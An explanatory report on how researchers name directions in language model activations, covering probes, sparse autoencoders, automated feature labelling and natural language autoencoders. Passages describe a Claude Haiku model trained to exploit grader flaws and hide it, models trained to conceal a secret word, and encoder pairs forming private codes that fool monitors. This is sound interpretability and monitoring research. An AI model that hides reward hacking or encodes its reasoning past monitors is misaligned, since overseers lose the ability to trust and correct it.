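# Naming directions in language model activations: model explanations, labelled text, behaviour and brain data as reference points

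## What is a direction inside a language model, and what does it take to name one?

Interpretability is the branch of AI research that studies what a neural network computes between its input and its output. Researchers who work on large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, often find a direction in a model's internal numbers and give it a name, such as "truth", "fear" or "word frequency". The network contains no such names, so a person or another model has to supply them, using evidence that may come from language models, text that people have labelled, behaviour, or recordings of human brains and bodies. Evidence from outside language models is useful partly because a model that checks another model's names may repeat its mistakes.

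A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a list of numbers and passes the list through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention block, which brings in information from other tokens, and a feed-forward block, which works on each token separately. Both blocks add their results to the list. After the last layer, the model multiplies the list by a final matrix to get a score for every token that could come next. An activation is the list of numbers at one layer for one token. It has hundreds or thousands of entries, so we can treat it as a point in a space with that many dimensions.

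A direction is a vector in a model's activation space. The idea that a direction can stand for a property of text goes back at least to 2013, when Mikolov and colleagues found that in the word vectors of an earlier kind of language model, "king" minus "queen" was close to "man" minus "woman". Researchers now call this idea the linear representation hypothesis. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) counted 11 new papers using the phrase in 2023 and 447 in 2025. The hypothesis has exceptions. For example, some models arrange the days of the week in a circle, which needs two dimensions.

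### Reading and steering

Two entries are enough to show the arithmetic. Take an activation h = (3, 1) and a direction v = (0.6, 0.8), which has length 1. Projection reads the activation's position along the direction by multiplying matching entries and adding the results:

h·v = 3 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2.6

Steering changes that position by adding a multiple of the direction while the model runs. With a multiple of α = 2,

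h + αv = (3 + 1.2, 1 + 1.6) = (4.2, 2.6)

and the new projection is 4.6, which is 2 more than before. What this does to the output depends on the later layers. Suppose the next step multiplies the activation by weights w = (1, 2) to get the score of some next word. The score was 3 + 2 = 5, and steering raises it to 4.2 + 5.2 = 9.4. Adding any amount of (2, −1) instead would have left the score at 5, because that direction lies at right angles to w. An activation can therefore vary along a direction without any effect on this output.

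### Finding a direction

Suppose the activations come from four statements. The two true statements give (3, 1) and (5, 5), and the two false ones give (0, −1) and (2, −1). The difference of means is the average of the true group minus the average of the false group, here (4, 3) − (1, −1) = (3, 4). Dividing by its length, 5, gives the v used above. *The Geometry of Truth* (2023) applied this method to models' activations on true and false statements, and reports that it identified truth directions better than other linear methods.

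A probe is a simple model, usually linear, that researchers train to predict a label or measurement from activations. In the toy case, the rule "true if h·v is above 1.5" classifies all four statements correctly. The rule "true if the first entry is above 2.5" does too, but it uses a different direction. Four examples are not enough to choose between them.

Yao, Li and Liu (2026) argue in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* that a probe and a difference of means are different mathematical objects, even when their numbers are the same. A difference of means is a displacement between two points in activation space, while a probe's weights are a rule for computing a score from an activation. If both are (0.6, 0.8) and the first axis is stretched to twice its length, the difference of means becomes (1.2, 0.8), but the probe's weights must become (0.3, 0.8) to give the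 same scores. A researcher who trains a probe and then steers the model by adding the probe's weights to the activation is therefore assuming a particular measure of length and angle, often without saying so.

The choice of labels matters as much as the method. Lee and colleagues describe a small model trained on move sequences from the board game Othello. Linear probes trained to tell white stones from black ones reached only 62 to 75% accuracy, while probes trained to tell "my stone" from "your stone" reached 99%. Anyone who had tried only the colour labels might have concluded that the model had no linear representation of the board.

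A sparse autoencoder needs no labels at all. It is a second network that rewrites each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, write the sum as

x ≈ b + Σ fᵢ(x) dᵢ

where x is the activation, b is a constant offset, each dᵢ is a direction of length 1, and fᵢ(x) is the strength of that direction in x. Training penalises both poor reconstruction and large total strength, which drives most of the strengths to zero. Each dictionary entry is a feature. The dictionary can hold more features than the activation has entries, because a network may pack many rarely needed features into overlapping directions, an arrangement known in the field as superposition. Bricken and colleagues rewrote activations with 512 entries in terms of 4,096 features. What came out was a set of numbered directions, one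 of them A/1/3450, with no names attached.

### Why coordinates carry no names

We can't read meanings straight off the individual entries of an activation, because the entries depend on the choice of axes. In the toy model, a rotation of about 53 degrees turns (x, y) into (0.6x − 0.8y, 0.8x + 0.6y), so the activation (3, 1) becomes (1, 3). Rotating the later weights to match changes them from (1, 2) to (−1, 2), and the score of the next word is still −1 + 6 = 5. The direction v becomes (−0.28, 0.96), and the projection onto it is still 2.6. The rotated model gives the same output as the original for every input, even though the first entry of this activation has changed from 3 to 1.

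In matrix form, the cancellation is (hQ)(QᵀW) = hW, where h is the activation, Q the rotation, Qᵀ its reverse and W the next layer's weights. In *SliceGPT*, Ashkboos, do Nascimento and colleagues (2024) proved that this extends to a whole transformer, the type of network behind most language models, by rotating the matrices at the input, in every block and at the output. The normalisation between blocks doesn't prevent this, because it divides each activation by its length, which a rotation doesn't change. Some transformers use a slightly different normalisation and need a conversion first, which also leaves the output unchanged. Yao and colleagues conclude more generally that a quantity that changes under such a rewriting is a property of one way of writing the model down, not of the model itself.

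The argument applies to the running list that passes between blocks, but not to the inside of a feed-forward block, where a nonlinear function acts on each entry separately and a rotation would change the computation. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) describes such a place as having a privileged basis, which encourages features to line up with single entries, or neurons, but often they do not. For example, Bricken and colleagues found that a feature for Arabic script in such a block has sizeable weights on 27 neurons, and no single neuron tracks it.

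Training may also slightly favour the original axes of the running list. De Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2026), in *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations*, matched each entry in one model to the best-correlated entry in another, using 12 models and 627 sentences. The average correlation was 0.27 on the original axes and 0.25 after a random rotation, and it was higher on the original axes in all 12 pairs. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) compared nine separately trained copies of a small model, Pythia-70m, and found that their axes differed by what looked like random rotations. The gap of 0.02 is small enough for both findings to be roughly right. It also does little to help name the axes. To study what the favoured axes meant, de Varda and colleagues had to compare them with something else, such as pairs of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences or people's ratings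 of words.

### Finding, naming and checking

The calculation on the four toy statements produced a direction, but it does not by itself justify calling that direction "truth". Suppose both true statements were about famous cities and both false ones were about little-known villages. The calculation would be the same, and "famous place" would describe the result equally well. Checking the name requires evidence that could distinguish between the two descriptions, such as activations on false statements about famous cities.

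Much published work does not separate these acts. *Gated Concept Adapters* (2026) describes a text classifier whose designers did. The classifier first learns its concepts without names. After training, the designers collect typical phrases and examples for each concept, and a language model helps propose and judge a short name. The designers then audit whether the collected evidence supports the name, and use separate interventions to test whether the classifier's predictions depend on the concept. Their stated reason for this precaution is that generated names can sound plausible when the evidence for them is weak.

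In this report, an anchor is the source of evidence used to name a direction or to check its name. A language model can be an anchor, as in a natural language autoencoder, where one model describes an activation in English and a second tries to rebuild the activation from the description. *The Geometry of Truth* used labelled text as its anchor, with labels recording which statements were true.

Behaviour can also be a reference point for naming a direction. Mohapatra and Bassett (2026), in *Task Context Shapes Component Roles in Language Models*, gave models several facts about a small graph and an instruction to report on fact 1 or fact 2. They subtracted the mean activation under "read fact 1" from the mean under "read fact 2", then added the difference while the written prompt still asked for fact 1. Gemma-2-9B and Qwen3-14B switched to fact 2, which is the basis for describing the added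 vector as a change of task. Andric (2025), in *Brain-Grounded Axes for Reading and Steering LLM States*, used brain activity as the reference point, with magnetic recordings from 12 people listening to stories.

### What a name asserts

Someone who calls a direction "truth" may be making any of four claims:

- information about truth is present in the activation;
- the model uses that information;
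- the direction is specific to truth, and does not also track other things;
- "truth" here means what people ordinarily mean by the word.

The presence of information is the easiest to establish. Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, measures it by mutual information, I(X, Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y), the amount by which knowing Y reduces the uncertainty H about X. Any value above zero counts, so this test is easy to pass. For example, a map of Toronto carries information about the ink at the factory that printed it, though people don't use that information to navigate. Yetman therefore says that a state represents something only if the system can exploit the information, doing so supports reliable behaviour, and the state plays a causal part in that behaviour.

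Experiments show that a model can encode information in a direction without needing that direction to answer correctly. Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026), in *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, trained small models on strings of nested brackets, in which each closing bracket must match the last one still open. A probe could read the depth of nesting from the activations, with a correlation of 0.67 between predicted and true depth. Removing the depth direction did not reduce the models' accuracy on the harder versions of the task. Blocking the single attention link from a closing bracket to its partner cut accuracy on distant pairs by about 97 percentage points. Other interventions suggested that depth still affects the attention step, even though the models did not need the depth directions to answer correctly.

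Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, analysed a truth probe for Gemma-2-9B, using prompts that told the model to answer deceptively. They split the probe's direction into sparse autoencoder features. Of the 100 features most aligned with the probe, only 12 were also among the 100 to which the model's True-or-False answer was most sensitive. Removing features on both lists flipped between 13 and 27% of answers, compared with 6% for features only on the probe's list and 1% for random ones. In one run over 800 statements, 86 answers flipped from True to False and 4 from False to True, and accuracy did not improve. The label "inclination to answer True" fits that pattern at least as well as "truth" does.

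Specificity, meaning whether a feature is active only on what its name describes, needs a separate test. For their Arabic-script feature, Bricken and colleagues built a score from the character set to estimate whether a token was in that script. Such tokens make up 0.13% of the training text but 81% of the tokens on which the feature is active. The share rises to 98% where the feature is strongly active and falls to 25% where it is barely active. The feature does not respond to all Arabic script. It is inactive on the prefix meaning "the", where another feature is active instead. When the researchers removed the feature, the model got worse at predicting Arabic-script tokens, which is evidence that the model uses it. They say they picked cases that were easy to score, and the same method would not work for a topic such as fantasy games, which no character set identifies.

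The same feature is active on Farsi and Urdu, which share the script. If its discoverers had named it "Arabic", most readers would have wrongly thought it represented the language, even though every measurement would still have been correct. Lee and colleagues point to a similar shift in the meaning of "gender", which refers to the step from "king" to "queen" in one study and to a bias in sentences about nurses in another.

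When a name fails on an example, the cause is not always clear. If the activation along a "truth" direction is high for a false statement, the name may be wrong, or the model may have the fact wrong. Harding's 2023 account of representation, which Yetman discusses, requires that a representation be capable of error. Yetman drops the requirement, because a map that is wrong about everything except the highways is still useful to a driver who stays on them. Allowing for error seems reasonable, but it lets researchers blame the model for every failure of a bad name, unless separate evidence shows what the model has got wrong.

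### Self-referential error

A self-referential error is a wrong name that goes undetected because the system checking it shares the assumptions or mistakes of the system that produced it. Suppose a language model is given the four toy statements and labels the direction "famous place", when it tracks truth. A second model with similar training, asked whether the name fits the same four statements, would probably approve it.

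Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, proved a more exact version for the pair of models in which one describes activations and the other rebuilds them from the descriptions. Suppose the words "true" and "false" are swapped in every description, and the rebuilding model swaps them back before rebuilding the activations. Every reconstruction score stays the same, but a person who reads the descriptions literally now gets the opposite of their original meaning. The result holds for any consistent relabelling that the rebuilding model can undo.

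Human labels for the same four statements would add a judgement from outside the pair, but they would not settle whether the direction tracks truth or fame, because the two coincide in every example. Fame is a confound, a property that varies together with the one of interest and could explain the result instead. Removing it requires statements in which truth and fame do not always coincide, whoever labels them.

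## How do language models come to name their own activations?

Researchers can write test statements by hand that separate truth from fame when they are naming one direction. A sparse autoencoder can have millions of features, too many to test this way, so researchers leave most of the naming to language models. In the older method, one model reads texts on which a feature is active and proposes a name, and another model tests the name. In the newer method, a natural language autoencoder (NLA), a model takes an activation as input and describes it in English.

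### Naming a feature from example texts

The names of some features are easy to guess from the words that activate them. *DECODE* (2026) mentions one feature active on "integral", "derivative" and "algebra", which suggests mathematics, and another active on "freind", "adress" and "recieve", which suggests spelling mistakes.

*Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills, Cammarata and colleagues, 2023) automated this kind of guess for single neurons. GPT-4 read text excerpts with a neuron's activation beside each token and wrote a short explanation of what the neuron responded to. A second model, the simulator, used the explanation to predict the neuron's activation on each token of new text. The explanation's score was the correlation between the predicted and actual activations. OpenAI, which published the work, released explanations for all 307,200 neurons of GPT-2 XL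 and acknowledged that people still wrote better ones than GPT-4.

Predictions made from an inaccurate name can still correlate highly with a feature's real activations. EleutherAI, a research group, describes a feature that is active on the word "stop", but only after "don't" or "won't". Suppose a sample of 100 tokens contains four such uses and one other "stop", and that the feature is either on or off. A simulator working from the name "the word 'stop'" would mark all five, but its predictions would still have a 0.89 correlation with the real activations. Other uses of "stop" may be far more common in ordinary text, but a sample full of excerpts on which the feature is active will contain few of them. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* tested GPT-4's explanations more strictly, as claims that a neuron is active on all and only the texts that refer to a concept,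 and found high error rates even for the most confident explanations.

Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, adapted the procedure to SAE features:

1. The researchers run the model over 10 million tokens of text and record where each feature is active.
2. For each feature, an explainer model (Llama 3.1 70B) reads 40 excerpts of 32 tokens, with the active tokens marked and their strengths listed.
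3. The explainer writes a name. One example is "Prepositions and verbs denoting directional movement or change".
4. A scorer model receives the name and new excerpts, and predicts in which of them the feature is active.

By their estimate, naming a million features this way costs about $200.

The scorer answers yes or no instead of predicting activation strengths. Each feature is inactive on more than 99.99% of text, so a good name has to fit the active cases and not the inactive ones. In the detection test, the scorer judges whole excerpts. In the fuzzing test, it sees excerpts with some tokens marked and judges whether the marks are in the right places. A name that identifies the right tokens but leaves out their context, like "the word 'stop'", can score high on fuzzing and lower on detection.

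The name also depends on which excerpts the explainer is given. If it is given only those with the strongest activations, its name tends to be specific and miss weaker uses. If the excerpts come from across the whole range, the name can become too broad to mean much. Some features have no simple name based on excerpts. One in Gemma 2 9B makes the model produce words related to reputation, but the texts that activate it follow no simple pattern. For such features, Paulo and colleagues gave the scorer text that the model wrote while they intervened on the feature, and measured how much the intervention raised the scorer's probability for the proposed name.

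Newer versions of the procedure use stricter tests to catch bad names. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), two models from different companies, Qwen2.5-32B and Mistral-Small-24B, each write names and test the other's. The test articles are different from those used to write the names. Some excerpts activate a feature with a similar direction but not the named feature, which makes them harder to rule out than random text.

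*Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (Marin-Llobet and Ferrando, 2026) describes an agent that revises the names it gives to features. To test a name, the agent writes 12 prompts that should activate the feature if the name is right, and 12 similar ones that should not. It runs them all through the model and uses the failures to propose a better name. For one feature, the first name was about expressions of knowledge in technology and troubleshooting. The revised names added that the text was informal French.

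A revised name ranked first for 64% of features when GPT-4o mini ran the agent, 79% with Gemini 2.5 Pro and 83% with Claude 4 Sonnet. These figures are limited evidence that revision improves names, because each original name competed with up to four revisions. With four revisions, one of them would rank first 80% of the time even if all five names were equally good.

Before any name exists, people write the prompts, choose the text and decide how many excerpts the explainer gets. They do not normally check each name afterwards, though Bills and colleagues did have contractors write and evaluate explanations for comparison with GPT-4's. A separate check compares the scorer's predictions with the feature's real activations. But Šekrst and Geld (2026) point out in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that Bills and colleagues themselves acknowledged this check can't distinguish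 what a neuron responds to from something that usually accompanies it.

### The two halves of a natural language autoencoder

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues introduced the natural language autoencoder (NLA) at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (May 2026). Slava Chalnev had independently arrived at a similar method. An NLA consists of two language models, both adapted from the target model, whose activations they describe. It has no dictionary of features.

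The verbalizer turns an activation into text. It receives a fixed prompt to describe a vector, with a placeholder token where the vector should go. The rescaled activation replaces the list of numbers the model would normally look up for that token. The verbalizer then writes four or five short passages.

The reconstructor turns the description back into an activation. It is a copy of the target model that stops at the layer the activation came from. It takes the description as input inside another fixed prompt, and a learned linear map with an offset converts its activation at the last token into an estimate of the original activation. The reconstructor has no access to the original text, so anything it gets right about this particular activation must come from the description.

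Training tries to minimise the average squared error,

L = E‖h − AR(z)‖²

where h is the activation, z is the verbalizer's description of it, AR(z) is the reconstructor's estimate and E is an average over many activations and descriptions. The researchers rescale every activation to length 1 first, so the NLA carries no information about how long the original was. They report success as the fraction of variance explained (FVE):

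FVE = 1 − L / E‖h − h̄‖²

Here h̄ is the average activation. An FVE of 1 means perfect reconstruction, and 0 means the reconstructor does no better than always giving the average.

We can calculate the FVE for the four toy statements if we skip the rescaling. Their activations were (3, 1), (5, 5), (0, −1) and (2, −1). The average is (2.5, 1), and the mean squared distance from it is 9.25. Suppose each description is a single word, "true" or "false", and the reconstructor outputs the average activation for that word's group, (4, 3) for "true" and (1, −1) for "false". The mean squared error is 3, so the FVE is 1 − 3/9.25, or about 0.68. Labelling the same groups "famous" and "obscure" would give the same score. This illustrates Denamganaï's proof that reconstruction can't determine what the words mean.

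### Training an NLA

The verbalizer and the reconstructor both start as copies of the target model. Without further training, the verbalizer responds with nonsense, because it has never been given an activation from a later layer in place of a word. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore begin by training both copies on worked examples, a step called a warm start. They cut texts off at random points and record the target model's activation at the last token. Claude Opus 4.5 summarizes the same texts. The verbalizer learns to produce each summary from the activation, and the reconstructor learns to produce the activation from the summary.

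Claude never sees the activation. The prompt asks it to imagine which four or five features of the text a language model would use to predict the next words, and the researchers acknowledge that this is deliberately leading. One text, about a purge at the Korean court in 1519, breaks off in the middle of the word "Joseon". Claude's summary mentions the unfinished name of the dynasty, the formal style of a historical chronicle and the coming account of a cabinet meeting. These are sensible guesses, based only on the text, about what a model might be computing.

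Later training can remove some of what Claude contributes. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* added a sentence to every summary saying that Carthage must be destroyed. The verbalizer learned to repeat the sentence, but further training removed it in fewer than 100 steps, probably because words that are the same in every description don't help the reconstructor and use up limited space. Anthropic's NLAs did keep the style of Claude's summaries, which were short paragraphs with topic headings.

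The later training is reinforcement learning, in which the verbalizer tries out descriptions and training favours those that earn a high reward. The reward for a description is the negative of its reconstruction error:

r = −‖h − AR(z)‖²

For the open-model NLAs, the verbalizer writes several descriptions of each activation, and training makes the better-scoring ones more likely. This indirect method is necessary because words can't be changed by small amounts to see whether the error falls. The reconstructor outputs a list of numbers, so it can learn from the same descriptions by ordinary regression. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) trained an NLA for the open model Qwen3-8B for 500 steps, using 256 activations per step and eight descriptions of each activation.

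Nothing in the reward requires readable English. In some early runs without the warm start, the text became garbled while the FVE went up. To keep the text readable, the researchers also penalise the verbalizer for moving away from its wording after the warm start. The penalty uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

KL = Σ p log(p/q)

where p is the probability that the verbalizer now gives to a possible next token, q is the probability that it gave after the warm start, and the sum runs over all tokens. If the warm-start version gave "true" and "false" equal chances and the trained version gives them 90% and 10%, the divergence is about 0.37. Bazzani and Mossing multiply the divergence by 0.01 before counting it against the verbalizer.

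The penalty preserves the warm-start version's way of writing but doesn't measure whether the text is true. A fluent false sentence incurs no extra penalty if the warm-start version was just as likely to write it.

No person labels activations or approves descriptions during this training, but people wrote most of the underlying text, and the researchers chose the layer, the strength of the penalty and the wording of the prompts. Their prompt to Claude influences the names most directly, because it lists examples of what to look for, such as grammar, genre, tone and the direction of an argument. After training, people decide which descriptions to believe.

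### What the training achieved

The warm start alone gave an FVE of about 0.3 to 0.4. Reinforcement learning raised it to between 0.6 and 0.8 in the NLAs for Claude Haiku 3.5, Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.6. The FVE rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of training steps, so each doubling of the steps added about the same amount. For the open model Gemma-3-27B, raising the FVE from 0.38 to 0.71 took a day and a half on 16 H100 chips.

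The two models could have reached such scores by developing a private code. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for one by paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their paragraphs and translating them into French. The FVE fell only slightly, which is evidence against a code that depends on exact wording. However, a code that consistently swapped "true" and "false" would probably survive translation.

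The descriptions also became more informative, though some of the gains were small. Another model answered classification questions from the Opus 4.6 descriptions with 83% accuracy after the warm start and 86% at the end. The writing, however, got worse. Bazzani and Mossing found that all their measures of usefulness improved over the first 100 steps, but some then got worse while reconstruction kept improving. For example, the descriptions became less likely to mention a plausible method for a maths problem that the model was about to answer.

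The best-known success of NLAs concerns early versions of Opus 4.6, which sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, Arabic or another language. In one transcript with a Russian reply, the NLA's descriptions suggested that the model represented the user as a native Russian speaker even before the word "vodka", the only obvious cue in the prompt. The model still answered in Russian when the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne". In five transcripts, each with a reply in a different language, the descriptions mentioned that language well before the reply began and hardly mentioned other foreign languages.

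The researchers suspected faulty training data, with prompts translated into English but responses left in the original language, and found such data when they searched. This is good evidence that the descriptions were useful, because the data existed whether or not the NLA was right. It doesn't show that "the user is Russian" is the best description of those activations, since "the reply will be in Russian" might have led the researchers to the same data.

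In a second test, researchers knew the correct answer in advance because they had trained a version of Haiku 3.5 to exploit flaws in the system that graded its answers, and to hide this. According to Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), an AI agent with access to an NLA uncovered this motive in 12 to 15% of attempts without seeing the training data. Agents with other interpretability tools did so in less than 3% of attempts.

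### How often the descriptions are wrong

NLA descriptions often contain false statements about the text the model was reading. For one text about Korean historical records, the description named a chronicle that the text never mentioned. To measure how common this is, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had Claude Haiku 4.5 split the Opus 4.6 NLA's descriptions into separate claims and compare each with the text. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* reports that 64% of claims about themes were accurate, compared with 28% of claims about named people, places and other entities, and 24% of claims about details. Most of the false claims were still related to the subject of the text.

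The researchers ran the NLA on the last ten tokens of each text and found that claims that appeared at several tokens were more likely to be true than claims that appeared at only one. Deleting a true claim from a description also harmed reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but this pattern was too noisy to show whether a particular claim was true. In practice, the researchers read descriptions for their themes and give a specific claim more weight when it recurs.

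The rate of false claims stayed roughly flat as the Claude NLAs were trained. The rate looks higher in open models. In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) examined the four open-model NLAs that Anthropic released and found that the text contradicted or failed to support 76 to 93% of the NLAs' claims. When they trained their own NLAs on three models, the share of such claims rose as reconstruction improved. They used different models and a different judge, so their figures aren't directly comparable with Anthropic's.

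Bazzani and Mossing tried rewarding accuracy directly. For a final 50 training steps, Claude Opus 4.8 scored each description from 1 to 9 for how well its claims matched the text and likely continuations of the text, and this score counted towards the reward. Accuracy improved substantially. When they used the same kind of reward throughout training, the verbalizer made fewer false claims, mainly by becoming vague. For example, it wrote of an "academic event or presentation announcement" where it had previously named a university.

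All these checks compare a description with the text, which anyone can read. A claim that the model suspects it is being tested cannot be checked this way, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for indirect support by changing how realistic the test seemed.

### From a description to a direction

An NLA describes a whole activation. A single description may cover the topic, the grammar and the likely next word, and nothing in it shows which part of the activation corresponds to which phrase. To get a direction, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues edit the description, reconstruct an activation from each version and subtract:

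Δ = AR(edited) − AR(original)

In the toy case, changing "false" to "true" gives the difference of means, (3, 4). The researchers used vectors like this to steer Opus 4.6, for example towards a different rhyme in a couplet.

The original method gets directions only from such pairs of reconstructions, but it is also possible to start with a direction and produce a description. In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) gave the verbalizer combinations of activations that were not used in its training. They began with word analogies, such as "king" minus "man" plus "woman". When the activations came from the words themselves, 80 to 87% of descriptions included the expected answer, and almost none mentioned the subtracted word.

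They then tried real differences, using models trained to conceal a secret word. They subtracted the original model's activation from the altered model's on the same input, and the verbalizer's description of the result named the secret word for most of the models. An NLA can therefore propose a name for a direction, at least when the difference is clear. Because the method rescales every input to the same length, the verbalizer can't distinguish a large difference from a very small one.

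### Activation Oracles and the logit lens

An Activation Oracle answers questions about an activation instead of describing it unprompted. Researchers train it on questions whose answers they already know from the text of a conversation. For instance, an instruction might tell a chatbot to construct a paradox about quantum mechanics. The oracle receives an activation from later in the conversation, along with a question about how the chatbot is engaging the user, and learns to mention paradoxes and quantum mechanics. An NLA's reinforcement learning, by contrast, uses no correct answers.

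Asking an oracle a question can suggest an answer. An oracle asked whether the model thinks the user is Russian could guess yes, so an NLA's unprompted mention of Russian is stronger evidence. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained their own oracles and found that rewording a question could raise or lower the oracles' scores by 10%. One oracle, given an activation from a conversation about bypassing electronic locks, produced a confident but made-up explanation about memorable brand names.

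The logit lens, a much simpler method, takes an activation from a middle layer and multiplies it by the model's final matrix, as if the activation had already passed through the remaining layers. This gives each token in the vocabulary a score, and the highest-scoring tokens are the reading. Each token thus has its own direction, and the token itself is the direction's name, so no explainer is needed. A newer version, the J-lens, first multiplies the activation by a matrix that estimates how changes at that layer affect the last layer on average.

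These methods can only name one token at a time. Gong, Huang and Wang (2026), in *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs*, gave Llama-3.1-8B a sentence about the boundary around an object whose gravity traps light. The model should first think of a black hole and then answer "event horizon". The J-lens ranked "black" eighth, but that token alone doesn't identify the concept as a black hole. Gong and colleagues had the model complete such fragments into phrases and then compared each phrase with the activation. On 2,400 prompts of this kind, the right phrase reached the top ten 37% of the time, averaged over five models. When the researchers added the right phrase to the candidates, it reached the top ten at least 80% of the time in every model, so the main difficulty was getting the model to generate the right phrase.

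## Can a good score inside the loop show that a name is true?

Reconstruction scores for NLAs and prediction scores for feature names are useful because nobody has to read the text to compute them. A high score is evidence that the text carries information about the activation, but much weaker evidence that the text is true. Denamganaï's proof about consistent relabelling shows why even a very high reconstruction score can't prove that it is.

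### Swapping "calm" and "angry"

Suppose an NLA describes a chatbot's activations while the chatbot reads messages from customers, half of whom are calm and half angry. A calm customer's message produces the activation (1, 0) and an angry customer's produces (0, 1). The verbalizer describes (1, 0) as "calm" and (0, 1) as "angry". The reconstructor turns "calm" into (0.96, 0.28) and "angry" into (0.28, 0.96). The squared error is 0.04² + 0.28² = 0.08 in both cases, and the mean squared distance from the average activation is 0.5, so the FVE is 1 − 0.08/0.5 = 0.84.

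Suppose the verbalizer swaps "calm" and "angry" everywhere, and the reconstructor swaps them back. For a calm customer, the verbalizer writes "angry", and the reconstructor treats this as "calm" and returns (0.96, 0.28). The error is still 0.08 and the FVE is still 0.84, but every description is wrong.

The first of Denamganaï's two propositions covers every such case. Let V(h) be the verbalizer's description of an activation h, and let σ be any rewriting of texts that a reverse rewriting, σ⁻¹, can undo. The new verbalizer writes σ(V(h)), and the new reconstructor applies σ⁻¹ before the old reconstructor, AR. The result is

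AR(σ⁻¹(σ(V(h)))) = AR(V(h))

The two rewritings cancel, so each activation gets the same reconstruction as before. Any score that depends only on activations and their reconstructions therefore stays the same.

The second proposition is about a monitor, meaning a person or model that reads the descriptions to find out what is true. A monitor reading the rewritten descriptions does as well as it would if it read the original ones and applied σ to each before interpreting it. In the example, a monitor that reads the swapped descriptions literally makes the same mistakes as one that reads the original descriptions but thinks "calm" means "angry". A monitor's success depends on whether it uses words the same way as the verbalizer, and the reconstruction score contains no information about that.

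The propositions do not show how often this happens in practice. Among the NLAs that people train, better reconstruction could tend to go with truer descriptions. Denamganaï cites one case in which it did not. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* compared a standard NLA with one whose warm start used implausible descriptions. Their final FVEs were 0.70 and 0.68, but a model judged 7.6% of the standard NLA's claims plausible and 0.7% of the other's.

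### Does starting from plain English prevent a swap?

The warm start and the KL penalty keep an NLA close to ordinary English. Suppose the warm-start version gives "calm" a 90% chance and "angry" a 10% chance when the customer is calm. Reversing these chances produces a divergence of about 1.76 on that word and doesn't improve reconstruction. Training therefore tends to preserve the usual meanings, and a wholesale swap is unlikely.

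The penalty gives less protection against a false word that helps the reconstructor, because the gain in reconstruction can outweigh it. Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, looked for such words using small NLAs and texts filled in from templates, so that the true content of every text was known. In all five standard training runs, the verbalizer and the reconstructor started from correct descriptions but developed private codes, which are false wordings that the reconstruction depends on. In one case, the code used a part of the template that the model had not yet read when the activation was recorded, so the wording could not have reported what the text said there.

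To check that these codes were private, Dingeto gave the descriptions to a reconstructor that had not trained with the verbalizer. Changing a coded claim made the reconstruction noticeably worse in 53 to 89% of cases with the original reconstructor, but in only 8 to 23% with the new one. Changes to true claims still affected the new one's reconstructions. Replacing the reconstructor can therefore reveal a private code, but not a mistake that both reconstructors learned from the same source.

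### Identifying a state and explaining it

A description can use every word in its ordinary sense and still be wrong about what an activation does. Šekrst and Geld illustrate this with a state that is active on words like "sorry" and "unfortunately". A description might say that the state is active on these words and that the model is deciding to soften bad news. The first part identifies the state and may be enough for the reconstruction. The second part explains what the state does. If the second part said instead that the model is estimating the reader's social class, the score would change only as much as the new wording affected the reconstruction, regardless of which explanation was true.

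Dingeto tested the released NLA for Qwen2.5-7B by changing one claim at a time in its explanations to a false alternative. Only about 2% of 1,517 specific claims made a noticeable difference to the reconstruction. The true share is probably higher, because a control test detected a topic known to be in the activation only 28% of the time. Reconstruction survived paraphrasing but collapsed when Dingeto masked the content words, so most of the score seems to come from the text's general subject.

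Some edits do have clear effects. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues steered Claude towards a different rhyme by changing "rabbit" to "mouse" in a description, which worked about half the time. In another test, they changed a description to say that even numbers were penalised instead of rewarded, and steering with that difference changed the model's choices. Šekrst and Geld accept that these states affect the output, but argue that the second result fits several explanations. The state could be a belief about the reward, a representation of the instructions, or a tendency to produce certain numbers, and steering would have the same effect in each case.

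### Telling a true account from a close false one

Denamganaï measured how much a monitor can learn from NLA descriptions, using the released NLAs for Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-3-12B. The activations came from near the end of 96 real chatbot conversations for Qwen and 93 for Gemma. For each conversation, a language model read the transcript and wrote short accounts of the topic, the genre or purpose, what the user did, and what the assistant did.

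Each account then went into a line-up with up to eight false rivals, which the same language model made by changing one or two claims, for example "reality-shifting" to "time-traveling". A judge with the transcript had to prefer the true account to each rival, regardless of which came first. These line-ups test whether a monitor can tell true claims from false ones. A second kind put the true account among accounts of other conversations, which only tests whether the monitor can identify the conversation.

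A monitor's score is the share of false accounts that it ranks below the true one, so guessing gives 0.5. But a line-up can give away its answer, since eight edited versions of one sentence have something in common that the original lacks. Denamganaï therefore ran each monitor again with evidence from the wrong conversation. The score from this run is the shuffled-evidence floor, and the monitor's gain is

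gain = (score − floor) / (1 − floor)

For example, a language model reading the Qwen descriptions scored 0.615 against the rivals, with a floor of 0.563. It gained 0.052 out of a possible 0.437, or about 12%. Without the floor, its score would have looked twice as far above guessing as the evidence justified.

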